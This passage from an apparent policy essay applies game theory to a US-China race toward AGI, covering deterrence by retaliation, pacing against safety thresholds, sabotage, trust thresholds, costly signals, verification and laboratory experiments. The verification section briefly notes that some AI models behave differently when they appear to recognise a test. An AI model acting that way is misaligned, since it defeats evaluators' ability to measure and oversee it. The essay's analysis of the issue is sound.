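| p | Average wait for AGI, in rounds | Longest delay that still deters, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 53 |

In this example, each country has to catch a breach within roughly half the time it expects AGI to take. Inspectors would have about a decade if AGI is twenty years away, but only about a year if it is two years away.

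Holding p fixed leaves out some of the worst cases because it assumes that AGI never gets closer, a limitation Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. If knowledge accumulates, p falls as AGI approaches, and so does the tolerable delay. Suppose both countries knew the round after which p would stay below 0.583. They would race from then on regardless of what had happened earlier, so that round would act as a known last round and restraint would unravel back to the present. Uncertainty about when that round will come helps prevent this, while confident forecasts of imminent AGI could do harm.

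The model also uses the same p whether the countries race or restrain, although racing ought to bring AGI sooner. If one country racing alone lowered p from 0.9 to 0.8, the longest tolerable delay would drop from five rounds to two.

The time available to detect a breach can shrink even while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, because most of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

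Inspection also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth its inspection costs after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, since Gan has no evidence for some of the national payoffs. He also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, although in his calibration a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while its rival cheats still reaches the most advanced level first. His more convincing result is that the time allowed for detection has to shrink if compute keeps growing.

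### Pacing against a safety threshold

The RAND model treats restraint as a fixed, slower course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at its own steady pace. Once the more capable firm's technology passes that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

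They compare two strategies, always racing and pacing. Two firms that are level with each other and at the safety threshold pace by advancing only as fast as safety does. If one firm is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", roughly the rate of disaster a firm faces if it races from the threshold.

At low hazard, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the main type studied has the firms pacing forever from a level start. Each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so the game is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of future racing cannot deter either firm. At intermediate hazard, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer mutual pacing, but each still does best to race if its rival will race regardless. At high hazard, pacing remains an equilibrium but always racing does not,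 because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold, each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The boundaries are then:

| Speed of safety progress, as a share of maximum development speed | Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least | Always racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most |
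|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms race if safety advances half as fast as capability and pace if it advances nine-tenths as fast. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. Safety research therefore has strategic value as well as direct value. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability, if the hazard grows steadily with the distance above the threshold.

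An agreement to pace is also easier to start early. If capability is already far above the threshold, even firms that follow the pacing strategy will race, because they would give up too much growth waiting for safety to catch up, and the systems they have already built would stay dangerous in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that, at low and intermediate hazard, a grim trigger can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in the RAND model because rivals see and answer a breach immediately, which leaves no time to profit from it.

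That temptation returns when firms can hide internal models. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and revealing it. A firm can speed up unseen during the lag, and it keeps the lead it built if its rival then races at the same speed. Pacing fails at low hazard and is sustainable at high hazard, whatever the lag. At intermediate hazard, it is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. With safety at half speed and the profit rates above, their formula allows a lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal work.

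*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), their earlier paper, gives a reason for caution about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, even where it would not be if firms saw stops instantly. But faster news does not always help when each firm suspects that the other may be unwilling ever to stop. A firm that expects to hear quickly whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. A joint stop is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, the firms always race. If it takes less than 0.6, detection is fast enough for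 a firm to stop first.

The players in both papers are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh extend the results to the United States and China only tentatively, in footnotes. Governments would presumably weigh the deaths in a disaster as well as the lost profits, which should make them more willing to pace. In these models, though, a lead raises profits but never lets the leader stop its rival from responding. If AGI gave one state that power, the threat of renewed racing would deter it much less.

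### Sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND study, models a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the one-shot version, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repetition makes competition and instability worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear once Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

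This is consistent with the folk theorem, since permanent hostility is also an equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But it gives reason to doubt that two rivals will gradually start cooperating merely because they keep interacting.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give sabotage the opposite role. In their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat of preventive sabotage deters states from bidding for AI dominance. In the repeated game, sabotage would be a harsher punishment than racing. If it cut a cheater's payoff after detection from 5 to 3 in the running example, the threshold would fall from 0.583 to 0.318, and at p = 0.9 the longest tolerable delay would double from five rounds to ten.

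But a country that can sabotage a cheater can also sabotage a rival that is keeping its word. If striking first raised T from 7.4 to 10, the threshold would rise back to 0.57, erasing nearly all of the benefit. Whether sabotage stabilises an agreement therefore depends on whether it works better as a response to cheating than as a first strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers an approach based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than on threats of preventive war.

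### Mistakes, new leaders and shifting power

The grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection, which is dangerous when governments can misread each other. If there is a 5 percent chance in each round that one side wrongly concludes that the other has raced, then at p = 0.9 there is a 31 percent chance that AGI arrives during a race that began by mistake. Tit-for-tat is not much better. After one misread move, the two countries take turns retaliating, and each averages a payoff of about 5, the same as in a permanent race, until another mistake happens to break the cycle.

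Under a more forgiving rule, both countries race for two rounds after an apparent breach and then return to restraint. In the running example, this is just enough to deter cheating, because a cheater gains 1.4 but then loses 1 in each of two rounds, an expected loss of 1.71 at p = 0.9. With the same rate of false alarms, the chance that AGI arrives during a mistaken race falls from 31 to 8 percent.

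Governments can forgive quickly only if they also detect cheating quickly, though. If a cheater could race unseen for three rounds, the punishment would have to last seven rounds to outweigh the gain, even without false alarms. Governments that detect breaches slowly must threaten longer races, so a false alarm does more harm.

A change of leader can end an agreement that both sides have kept. Suppose that in each round there is a 5 percent chance that a new leader on one side openly abandons it and both countries race from then on. This reduces the reward for restraint today, because the agreement may not last. Under the grim trigger at p = 0.9, the longest tolerable detection delay falls from five rounds to three. An outgoing leader may also be a problem, because a president in a final term who cares only about results while in office has a known last round, however far ahead the country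 itself looks. Laws and treaties that are hard to undo would help with both problems, provided the other side expects them to last.

Shifts in relative power are harder to deal with, because they give even a patient government a reason to race now. Suppose a country expects its chance of coming first to fall from 50 percent next round if both sides restrain, but to stay at 50 percent if they race. At p = 0.9 in the running example, it will break the agreement if it expects that chance to fall below about 39 percent. This would worry whichever country believes that restraint lets the other catch up, which could be the United States if a slower pace at the frontier gave China time to build more chips.

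In Gan's model, a follower six months behind could catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An inspection schedule designed around today's American lead in computing would therefore need tightening as China caught up in computing power.

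## Trust, signals and verification in theory

In a stag hunt, each country's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd treated that expectation as a probability. His 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, quoted in Wheeler (2008), defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation (R) to exploiting one's own side (T). Treating this belief as a probability lets us ask how strong it has to be before restraint becomes the better choice.

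### How much trust is enough

Let t be the probability, in American eyes, that China will restrain. If the United States restrains, it gets R with probability t and S otherwise. If it races, it gets T with probability t and P otherwise. Restraint is at least as good as racing if

tR + (1 − t)S ≥ tT + (1 − t)P

In a stag hunt this simplifies to

t ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. A country loses P − S by showing restraint when its rival races, and gains R − T by showing restraint when its rival does too.

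The payoffs that Abraham and colleagues use make this very simple. In their model, P − S equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), and R − T equals c minus the same amount. The two add up to c, so the threshold is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

In the running example the top line is 2.4.

| c | P − S | R − T | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | −1.4 | No level of trust is enough |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
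| 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 0.2 |

The more dangerous a country thinks racing is, the less it has to trust its rival before it will hold back. A government that puts c at 3 needs to be 80 percent sure of the other side, while one that puts it at 6 needs to be only 40 percent sure. At c = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot produce restraint if the countries play it only once. Restraint was possible at c = 1 in the repeated games of the previous section, but it came from fear of retaliation and did not require trust in Kydd's sense.

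The other models imply very different thresholds. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs put it at only 11 percent, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, which make T equal to R, require certainty. The LessWrong model assumes that losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, its threshold is 44 percent. If losing to the rival is instead four times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 67 percent.

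Each country has its own trust threshold, and both have to meet theirs. If Washington puts c at 6 and Beijing puts it at 3, Washington needs 40 percent trust and Beijing needs 80 percent. The less worried government needs more reassurance, so the more worried one must do most of the persuading.

A government can also believe that its rival would like mutual restraint and still doubt that the rival will show restraint. Suppose the United States is 90 percent sure that China ranks R above T, but only 85 percent sure that a China with that preference would trust the United States enough to act on it. The United States then puts the chance of Chinese restraint at about 77 percent, short of the 80 percent needed at c = 3. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing because each doubts that the other trusts it.

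Wheeler objects to explaining trust this way. Following the philosopher Martin Hollis, he argues that people who only pursue their own interests can never pass up a profitable chance to exploit someone, and that real trust requires a willingness to pass up such chances. The rivals in Kydd's model cooperate only because it serves their interests. This seems a reasonable simplification for modelling governments, but it means that trust lasts only as long as the payoffs favour cooperation. If one government came to think the danger was much smaller, its T could rise above its R, and its rival would no longer have grounds to trust it.

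### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained why trust is hard to build even among states that want nothing from each other. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut rivals off from their colonies. AI creates a similar problem. A model that can find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, and computing power bought for one purpose can be used for another.

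The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't realise they are in it. Jervis cites a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed only at aggressors and that any country that objected was like the guilty man who flees when nobody is chasing him. Someone who reasons this way treats a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes something close to this in AI. He writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Americans increasingly see China's AI development as a systemic challenge, while American talk of security is widely seen in China as cover for containing it.

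Planners sometimes leave out the option of mutual restraint. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army compared three possibilities for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. Building looked like the safer choice. As Jervis points out, the army never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. People who consider only who wins the AI race leave out the same possibility.

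Jervis's remedies correspond to the terms of the threshold. Raising R or S, or lowering T or P, reduces the trust a country needs. He thinks the fear of being exploited, which corresponds to a low S, drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued along these lines that the American lead was large enough for the United States to withstand a Soviet success, while supporters thought one would be a catastrophe.

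In the running example at c = 3, if stronger cyber defences and spare computing capacity halved the loss from restraining alone, raising S from 0.6 to 1.8, the threshold would fall from 80 to 67 percent. This kind of resilience is attractive because a country can build it without the other's consent. But Jervis warns that if a state becomes so secure that a breakdown of cooperation would hardly hurt it, others have little leverage over its behaviour and will trust it less. This warning applies to whichever country is stronger.

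The dilemma nearly disappears if defensive measures look different from offensive ones. States that want only to protect themselves can then recognise each other and get some warning when another state prepares to attack. Jervis admits that the distinction is often hard to draw. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. The distinction seems even harder to draw for AI, since the same chips can train a medical model or a military one. A few measures are clearly defensive, such as patching software, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and researching how to control AI systems.

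A government alert to the security dilemma can mistake an aggressive rival for a frightened one. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom concessions could satisfy, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. A government therefore needs some way to tell whether its rival is only frightened.

### Signals a pretender would not send

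One way is a costly signal, an act that a side planning to race would lose too much by imitating. In the running example, suppose China will restrain if it believes the United States will, and will race otherwise. An honest American government puts c at 3, so it gets 6 if China believes it and 3 if not, a gain of 3 from being believed. A pretender puts c at 1 and plans to race whatever happens. It gets 7.4 if China believes it and 5 if not, a gain of 2.4. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by more than 2.4 but less than 3 is therefore worth sending for the honest government but not for the pretender.

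In general, the signal's cost must lie between the pretender's T − P and the honest side's R − P. The more dangerous the honest side thinks a race would be, the higher the cost it will accept to prevent one. At c = 6 it would accept a cost of up to 6, which makes the range much wider.

The best signals hurt a dishonest government more than an honest one. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives the example of cutting military investment, which hurts an expansionist state more than one that never meant to expand. In AI, a long testing period before each release would be a small burden for a country that planned to go slowly anyway but would hold back one that planned to race. The standard historical example of such signals is Mikhail Gorbachev's series of military concessions in the late 1980s.

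The example so far assumes the United States is certain that China would respond in kind. If it is only 90 percent sure, the range of acceptable costs narrows to between 2.16 and 2.46. At 80 percent, the trust threshold, the range disappears. A simple payment of this kind can therefore prove the sender's honesty only if the sender already trusts the receiver.

In Kydd's model, as Yoder and Haynes describe it, two states play the same game twice, with different stakes the first time. Neither knows whether the other is honest (has stag-hunt payoffs) or a pretender (has prisoner's dilemma payoffs). If the first-round stakes are too small, a pretender cooperates in order to cheat later, when it would gain more. If they are too large, even an honest state is afraid to cooperate. In a range between these, honest states cooperate and pretenders do not, so each state learns which type the other is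 before the larger decision.

With c at 3 for honest states and 1 for pretenders, the ranges are as follows.

| Chance each gives to the other's being honest | First-round stakes needed to expose a pretender, as a share of the second | Largest first-round stakes an honest state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 167% |
| 20% | 22% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% |

Some range of reassuring signals exists however little the two sides trust each other. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) gives the underlying condition that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The existence of such signals is a serious problem for offensive realists, who hold that states can never learn enough about each other's intentions and so must assume the worst.

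The result is less reassuring in practice. At 10 percent trust, the first issue has to be worth between 10 and 14 percent of the main one, and no government can measure the other's payoffs that precisely. Yoder and Haynes also tested the model in a laboratory and found that people cooperated much less than it predicts. Greater fear of the technology would help here too, by widening the range. If honest states put c at 6, the range at 20 percent trust grows from 22–33 percent to 22–100 percent.

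AI raises two further difficulties. The first round has to finish before the second begins, so there may be no time for a test if AGI is close. A state's behaviour on the first issue also has to be evidence of how it would act on the second. Complying with a joint six-month limit on the largest training runs might be such evidence, because a country that meant to race would give up a chance to pull ahead. Complying with an agreement to label AI-generated images would not be, because a country could do so and still race.

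### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed another route in the early 1960s, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side would take a series of conciliatory steps on its own, announcing each in advance as part of a deliberate policy and inviting the other side to reciprocate. It would keep going for some time even if the other side didn't respond. According to the Belfer Center, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, and President Kennedy knew Osgood's book.

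This protects the side that goes first, but it is in tension with Kydd's argument, because a step small enough to be safe may also be small enough for a pretender to copy. One answer is that the costs add up. Ten steps that each cost 0.27 cost 2.7 in total, which is within the range of 2.4 to 3 worked out above. This works only if the costs can't be recovered, and a pretender that can reverse its steps just before the main decision recovers much of what they cost. Reversibility makes a step safer but less informative, so a government has to trade safety against information.

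Jervis recommends the superficially similar approach of breaking one large transaction into many small ones, so that neither side gains or loses much from a single breach. Cooperation under this approach is likely and therefore reveals little about intentions. Even a state with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma prefers mutual cooperation (R) to mutual defection (P), so it will cooperate through many small exchanges if it expects to cheat on a large one at the end. Osgood's steps differ because the sender gives something up whether or not the other side responds. If AGI is the large transaction at the end, a good record on small exchanges is weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks.

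### Why a promise may be worth nothing

Game theorists call a promise cheap talk if making it does not affect the players' payoffs. The mathematician Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that cheap talk should not change behaviour even in a stag hunt. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reproduces his example, which in the present notation has R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. A player who intends to play safe by defecting gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 if not, and so promises to cooperate in the hope that the other will. Honest and dishonest players therefore make the same promise, and the listener learns nothing from it.

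The objection depends on T being larger than P. In Rousseau's story, a hunter who goes after a hare may be able to catch it whatever the others do, in which case he has no reason to lie to them. In the RAND model of the AI race, however, a country that intends to race always gains from its rival's restraint, by 2.4 in the running example, so its government has an incentive to call for caution.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin found this argument forceful but doubted that people would behave that way. They replied that if the listener believes the promise, the speaker does best by keeping it in a stag hunt, since R is above T, but by breaking it in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise in a stag hunt can therefore help two sides settle on the better equilibrium when both are already inclined to. When Charness tested this in the laboratory, messages helped a great deal in stag hunts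 and hardly at all in a prisoner's dilemma.

Farrell added that the force of Aumann's objection depends on timing. The objection is compelling if a player chooses a move first and a message afterwards. It is less clearly so if the message comes first, because the speaker may still be deciding and may be swayed by the prospect of being believed. For governments, this suggests that a declaration made before a large data-centre programme begins deserves more weight than the same declaration made after the money is committed. Neither declaration deserves much weight by itself if c is low enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

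### Verification as a substitute for trust

Checking what the other side does reduces the need to guess. Suppose that inspection catches a country racing alone with probability d, early enough for its rival to start racing on equal terms. Both then get P. The honest side gets S less often and the cheater gets T less often. With the RAND payoffs, the trust threshold becomes

(1 − d)(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

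| Chance of catching a breach in time | Threshold at c = 1 | At c = 3 | At c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No level is enough | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | No level is enough | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

At c = 3, an inspection system that misses half of all breaches still halves the trust required. At c = 1, trust could not turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but inspection does once the chance of detection passes 0.583, the same threshold as in the repeated game.

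This works only if both sides believe in the system. A satellite that secretly catches every breach protects its owner, but it can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The calculation also assumes that breaches can be caught in time, which depends on what observable evidence they leave.

| | What outsiders can see | What access would add | What stays hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, imports and factory output | A count on site | Chips that a country rents abroad or buys indirectly |
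| Data centres | Buildings, cooling and power supply | Actual use of the machines | Small sites, and the purpose of the work |
| Training runs | Very little | Records that an inspector can partly repeat | Work outside the records |
| Unreleased models | Almost nothing | Tests of the model itself | Models that the developer has not declared |

Large data centres are the easiest to observe because they need so much electricity and cooling. Even so, outside estimates can be imprecise. The top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is about four times the bottom. That precision is enough to notice a new site on the scale of Colossus 2, but far too low to enforce a cap to within 20 percent. Counting sites inside China would also miss the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. An agreement on computing power would therefore need access to sites and some cooperation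 from third countries.

It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. From outside, chips training a new model look much like chips answering users' questions. If inspectors had access, a developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and the inspectors could repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether the results match. This would show that a declared run took place as described, but it would not rule out other, undeclared runs. Better training methods also let the same chips produce more capable models, so a fixed cap on computing permits more over time.

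Unreleased models matter most for the race and are the hardest models to observe. A government could keep such a model secret indefinitely. If a developer hands over a model, tests can measure what it does, although some models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. New research ideas are even harder to detect because they exist in people's heads and in small experiments.

Every increase in access exposes more secrets. An inspector who can copy the weights has the model, and one who sees the training records may learn the methods behind it. The layout of a data centre would help anyone who wanted to sabotage it, which would be especially concerning if the agreement relied on the threat of sabotage. The leader has more to lose from inspections than the follower. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is worth c more than mutual racing, so a country that sets c at 3 should refuse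 inspections that would expose secrets worth more than 3 to it. Designers could limit the exposure with sealed devices that report only whether a rule has been kept. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the device, though this is a smaller problem than trusting its intentions.

Roussel and colleagues accept that a mutual pause could be in both countries' interests and still fail for lack of verification. Jervis is less worried about imperfect inspection. He notes that even a perfect system could not guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful, but he thinks a system meets much of the need if it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later ones. The table of thresholds supports him at c = 3 or above, where mediocre inspection combined with moderate trust is enough. Governments that see less danger need good inspection, so the difficulty of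 seeing inside laboratories matters most for them.

### Can cooperation start without trust?

Xiao thinks Chinese and Western officials tend to expect trust at different stages of cooperation. In Western security practice, rules and transparency gradually produce trust. In China's, trust is more often a precondition for cooperation, and formal cooperation on sensitive technology without it seems to carry more risk than benefit. If that is right, an American offer to build trust through inspections could look to Beijing like a demand to cooperate before trust exists. In Kydd's model, trust is both a precondition and a result, because states need some trust to cooperate and can build more by cooperating on something smaller first.

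In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao considers broad trust between the two countries unrealistic for now and proposes narrower steps to make miscalculation less likely. They could exchange information about AI failures and accidents, discuss misuse, agree on baseline principles for high-risk systems and keep channels open for a crisis. She says this matters even between committed rivals because one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack, and the systems act too fast to leave much time to find out. She wants to handle such risks separately from the competition over capabilities.

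The threshold formula supports her on the first point. A government that shares an accident report and gets none in return loses little. If that loss is 0.1, and sharing is worth 1 more than silence when the other side also shares, the threshold is only 9 percent, which almost any two governments could meet.

The same arithmetic explains why such agreements might leave the race unchanged. If an honest government stands to lose so little by sharing reports that it would take the risk at 9 percent trust, a government that intends to race would also lose little by sharing them, so signing up reveals almost nothing about whether a government will race. Xiao hopes that practical steps will gradually rebuild a minimum of trust, and they may do so by giving experts on each side a better idea of how the other thinks. But by Kydd's reasoning, these steps will build trust in the other side's restraint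 at the frontier only when a government that intends to race would lose something by taking them.

Narrow cooperation could still affect the race by changing what governments believe about the danger. If shared accident reports persuaded both governments that c was 6 instead of 3, the trust they needed would fall from 80 to 40 percent, without either becoming more trustworthy. But if hotlines and common tests made racing safer, and c fell from 3 to 2, mutual racing would become less harmful, while racing alone would yield 6.4, more than the 6 from mutual restraint. The stag hunt would then turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

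## Laboratory experiments: how people play these games

The models so far assume that players weigh their payoffs correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Experimenters can check this by paying people to play the games. Most of these experiments use payoff tables with no story attached, but one recent experiment puts the players in a technology race.

### A laboratory AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and told each to act for a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A Safe move took a player forward one step, and an Unsafe move one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race should last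 nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe moves carried a delayed risk. Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

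Players also earned a little in each round, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Those payoffs form a deadlock, so mutual caution is worthwhile only because of the risk of a setback at the end. The table gives the expected payoffs for a whole race, including the prize and the risk, when players make the same move in every round. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

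| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over a whole race | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

A maximum risk between about 13 and 51 percent would have made the whole race a prisoner's dilemma, but no group played with a maximum risk in that range.

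The two stag hunts require very different amounts of trust. For always Safe to be a better choice than always Unsafe, a player needs to be 68 percent sure that the other will play Safe when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 3 percent sure when it is 90 percent. People were no more careful at 90 percent, contrary to a prediction that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered (recorded publicly before collecting data). A second preregistered prediction, that people's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task would be related to their Unsafe choices, also failed.

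One likely reason is that a tiny lead wins the race. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so it raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. So always playing Safe is not an equilibrium when a rival can play Unsafe for just one round. Of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, only tit-for-tat was an equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90 percent. A tit-for-tat player facing an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and loses the prize, but never risks a setback.

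People chose Unsafe more often in the 10 percent group, but the difference is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk. The experimenters added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups.

In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That looks like tit-for-tat, though some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for such differences between pairs, the estimate is smaller and just misses statistical significance.

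The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. The effect is statistically significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates are reversed, with those further ahead more likely to stay Unsafe. The first pattern fits the model by Roussel and colleagues in which a laggard races while the leader pauses, but it needs to be tested again.

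The experiment does not directly test the US-China case. Each player bore only their own risk of a setback, so one player's recklessness could make the other lose the prize but could never cause the other a setback. In most models of the AI race, the danger falls on both countries, and the loser can't avoid it by staying slightly behind. Every participant also faced a rival, so the results can't show how much more careful people would have been without one.

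### Repetition and experience

There is far more evidence on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, each game ended after a random number of rounds, and people played many games in a row, usually with a new partner each time.

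The shadow of the future has a strong effect, but mainly on people with practice, who learn to defect when another round is unlikely and to cooperate when it is likely. In the survey's estimates for one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent increases cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game, and from 20 to 81 percent in their fifteenth.

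The United States and China will not be able to repeat the AI race fifteen times and learn from each round, so the figures for beginners may be the better guide to their behavior. Their governments have experience of other long rivalries, but nobody knows how much of it carries over to AI.

The experiments also show that the folk theorem guarantees little about how people will play. By the seventh game, only 49 percent of people cooperated in the opening round when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent when it was not. People seem to worry about cooperating when the other player doesn't. The loss from doing so, P − S, does not appear in the condition for the grim trigger, yet Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate less as it grows. This supports Jervis's view that fear of being exploited is a large part of why cooperation fails.

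They also use a measure that works like the trust threshold, adapted to repeated games. It is the lowest probability that the other player uses grim trigger, rather than always defecting, at which cooperation is worthwhile. The next table applies this measure and their regressions to the running example at c = 1, where restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of another round passes 0.583.

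| Chance of another round | Trust needed | Predicted opening cooperation, first game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No level is enough | 38% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 72% | 41% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 44% | 44% |

At a 0.9 chance of continuation, restraint is comfortably an equilibrium and needs only 24 percent trust, but fewer than half of players are predicted to open with it. If two players decided independently, both would do so about one time in five. The exact percentages deserve little weight for governments. Dal Bó and Fréchette put more faith in comparisons between treatments than in analyses that depend on an exact chance of continuation. Still, the predictions suggest that restraint is unlikely when the future is only just long enough to make it possible.

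Experiments also support the claim that a known last round harms cooperation. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length, and found that people cooperated more when the ending was random. In fixed-length games, cooperation usually collapses towards the end, but people often cooperate for some time before that, even though strict backward reasoning implies they should defect from the first round. A forecast that AGI will arrive in a particular year might therefore do less damage to cooperation early on than the theory implies, and more as the date approaches.

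Three standard strategies from theory, always defecting, the grim trigger and tit-for-tat, together account for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers have estimated strategies or asked players for them. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and gender, patience, altruism or risk aversion in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium. In one of the experiments they review, most players said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run. This makes the results somewhat more relevant to governments, since a finding that depended on personal kindness would be harder to apply to them.

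### Expectations and conversation

Kydd defines trust as an expectation about the other side's conduct, and experiments suggest that this kind of trust matters more for cooperation than a general tendency to trust others. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 results from social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. People's cooperation correlated at 0.58 with their expectations of their partner, but at only 0.26 with their general tendency to trust. The correlation with expectations was stronger in games with a sharper conflict of interest.

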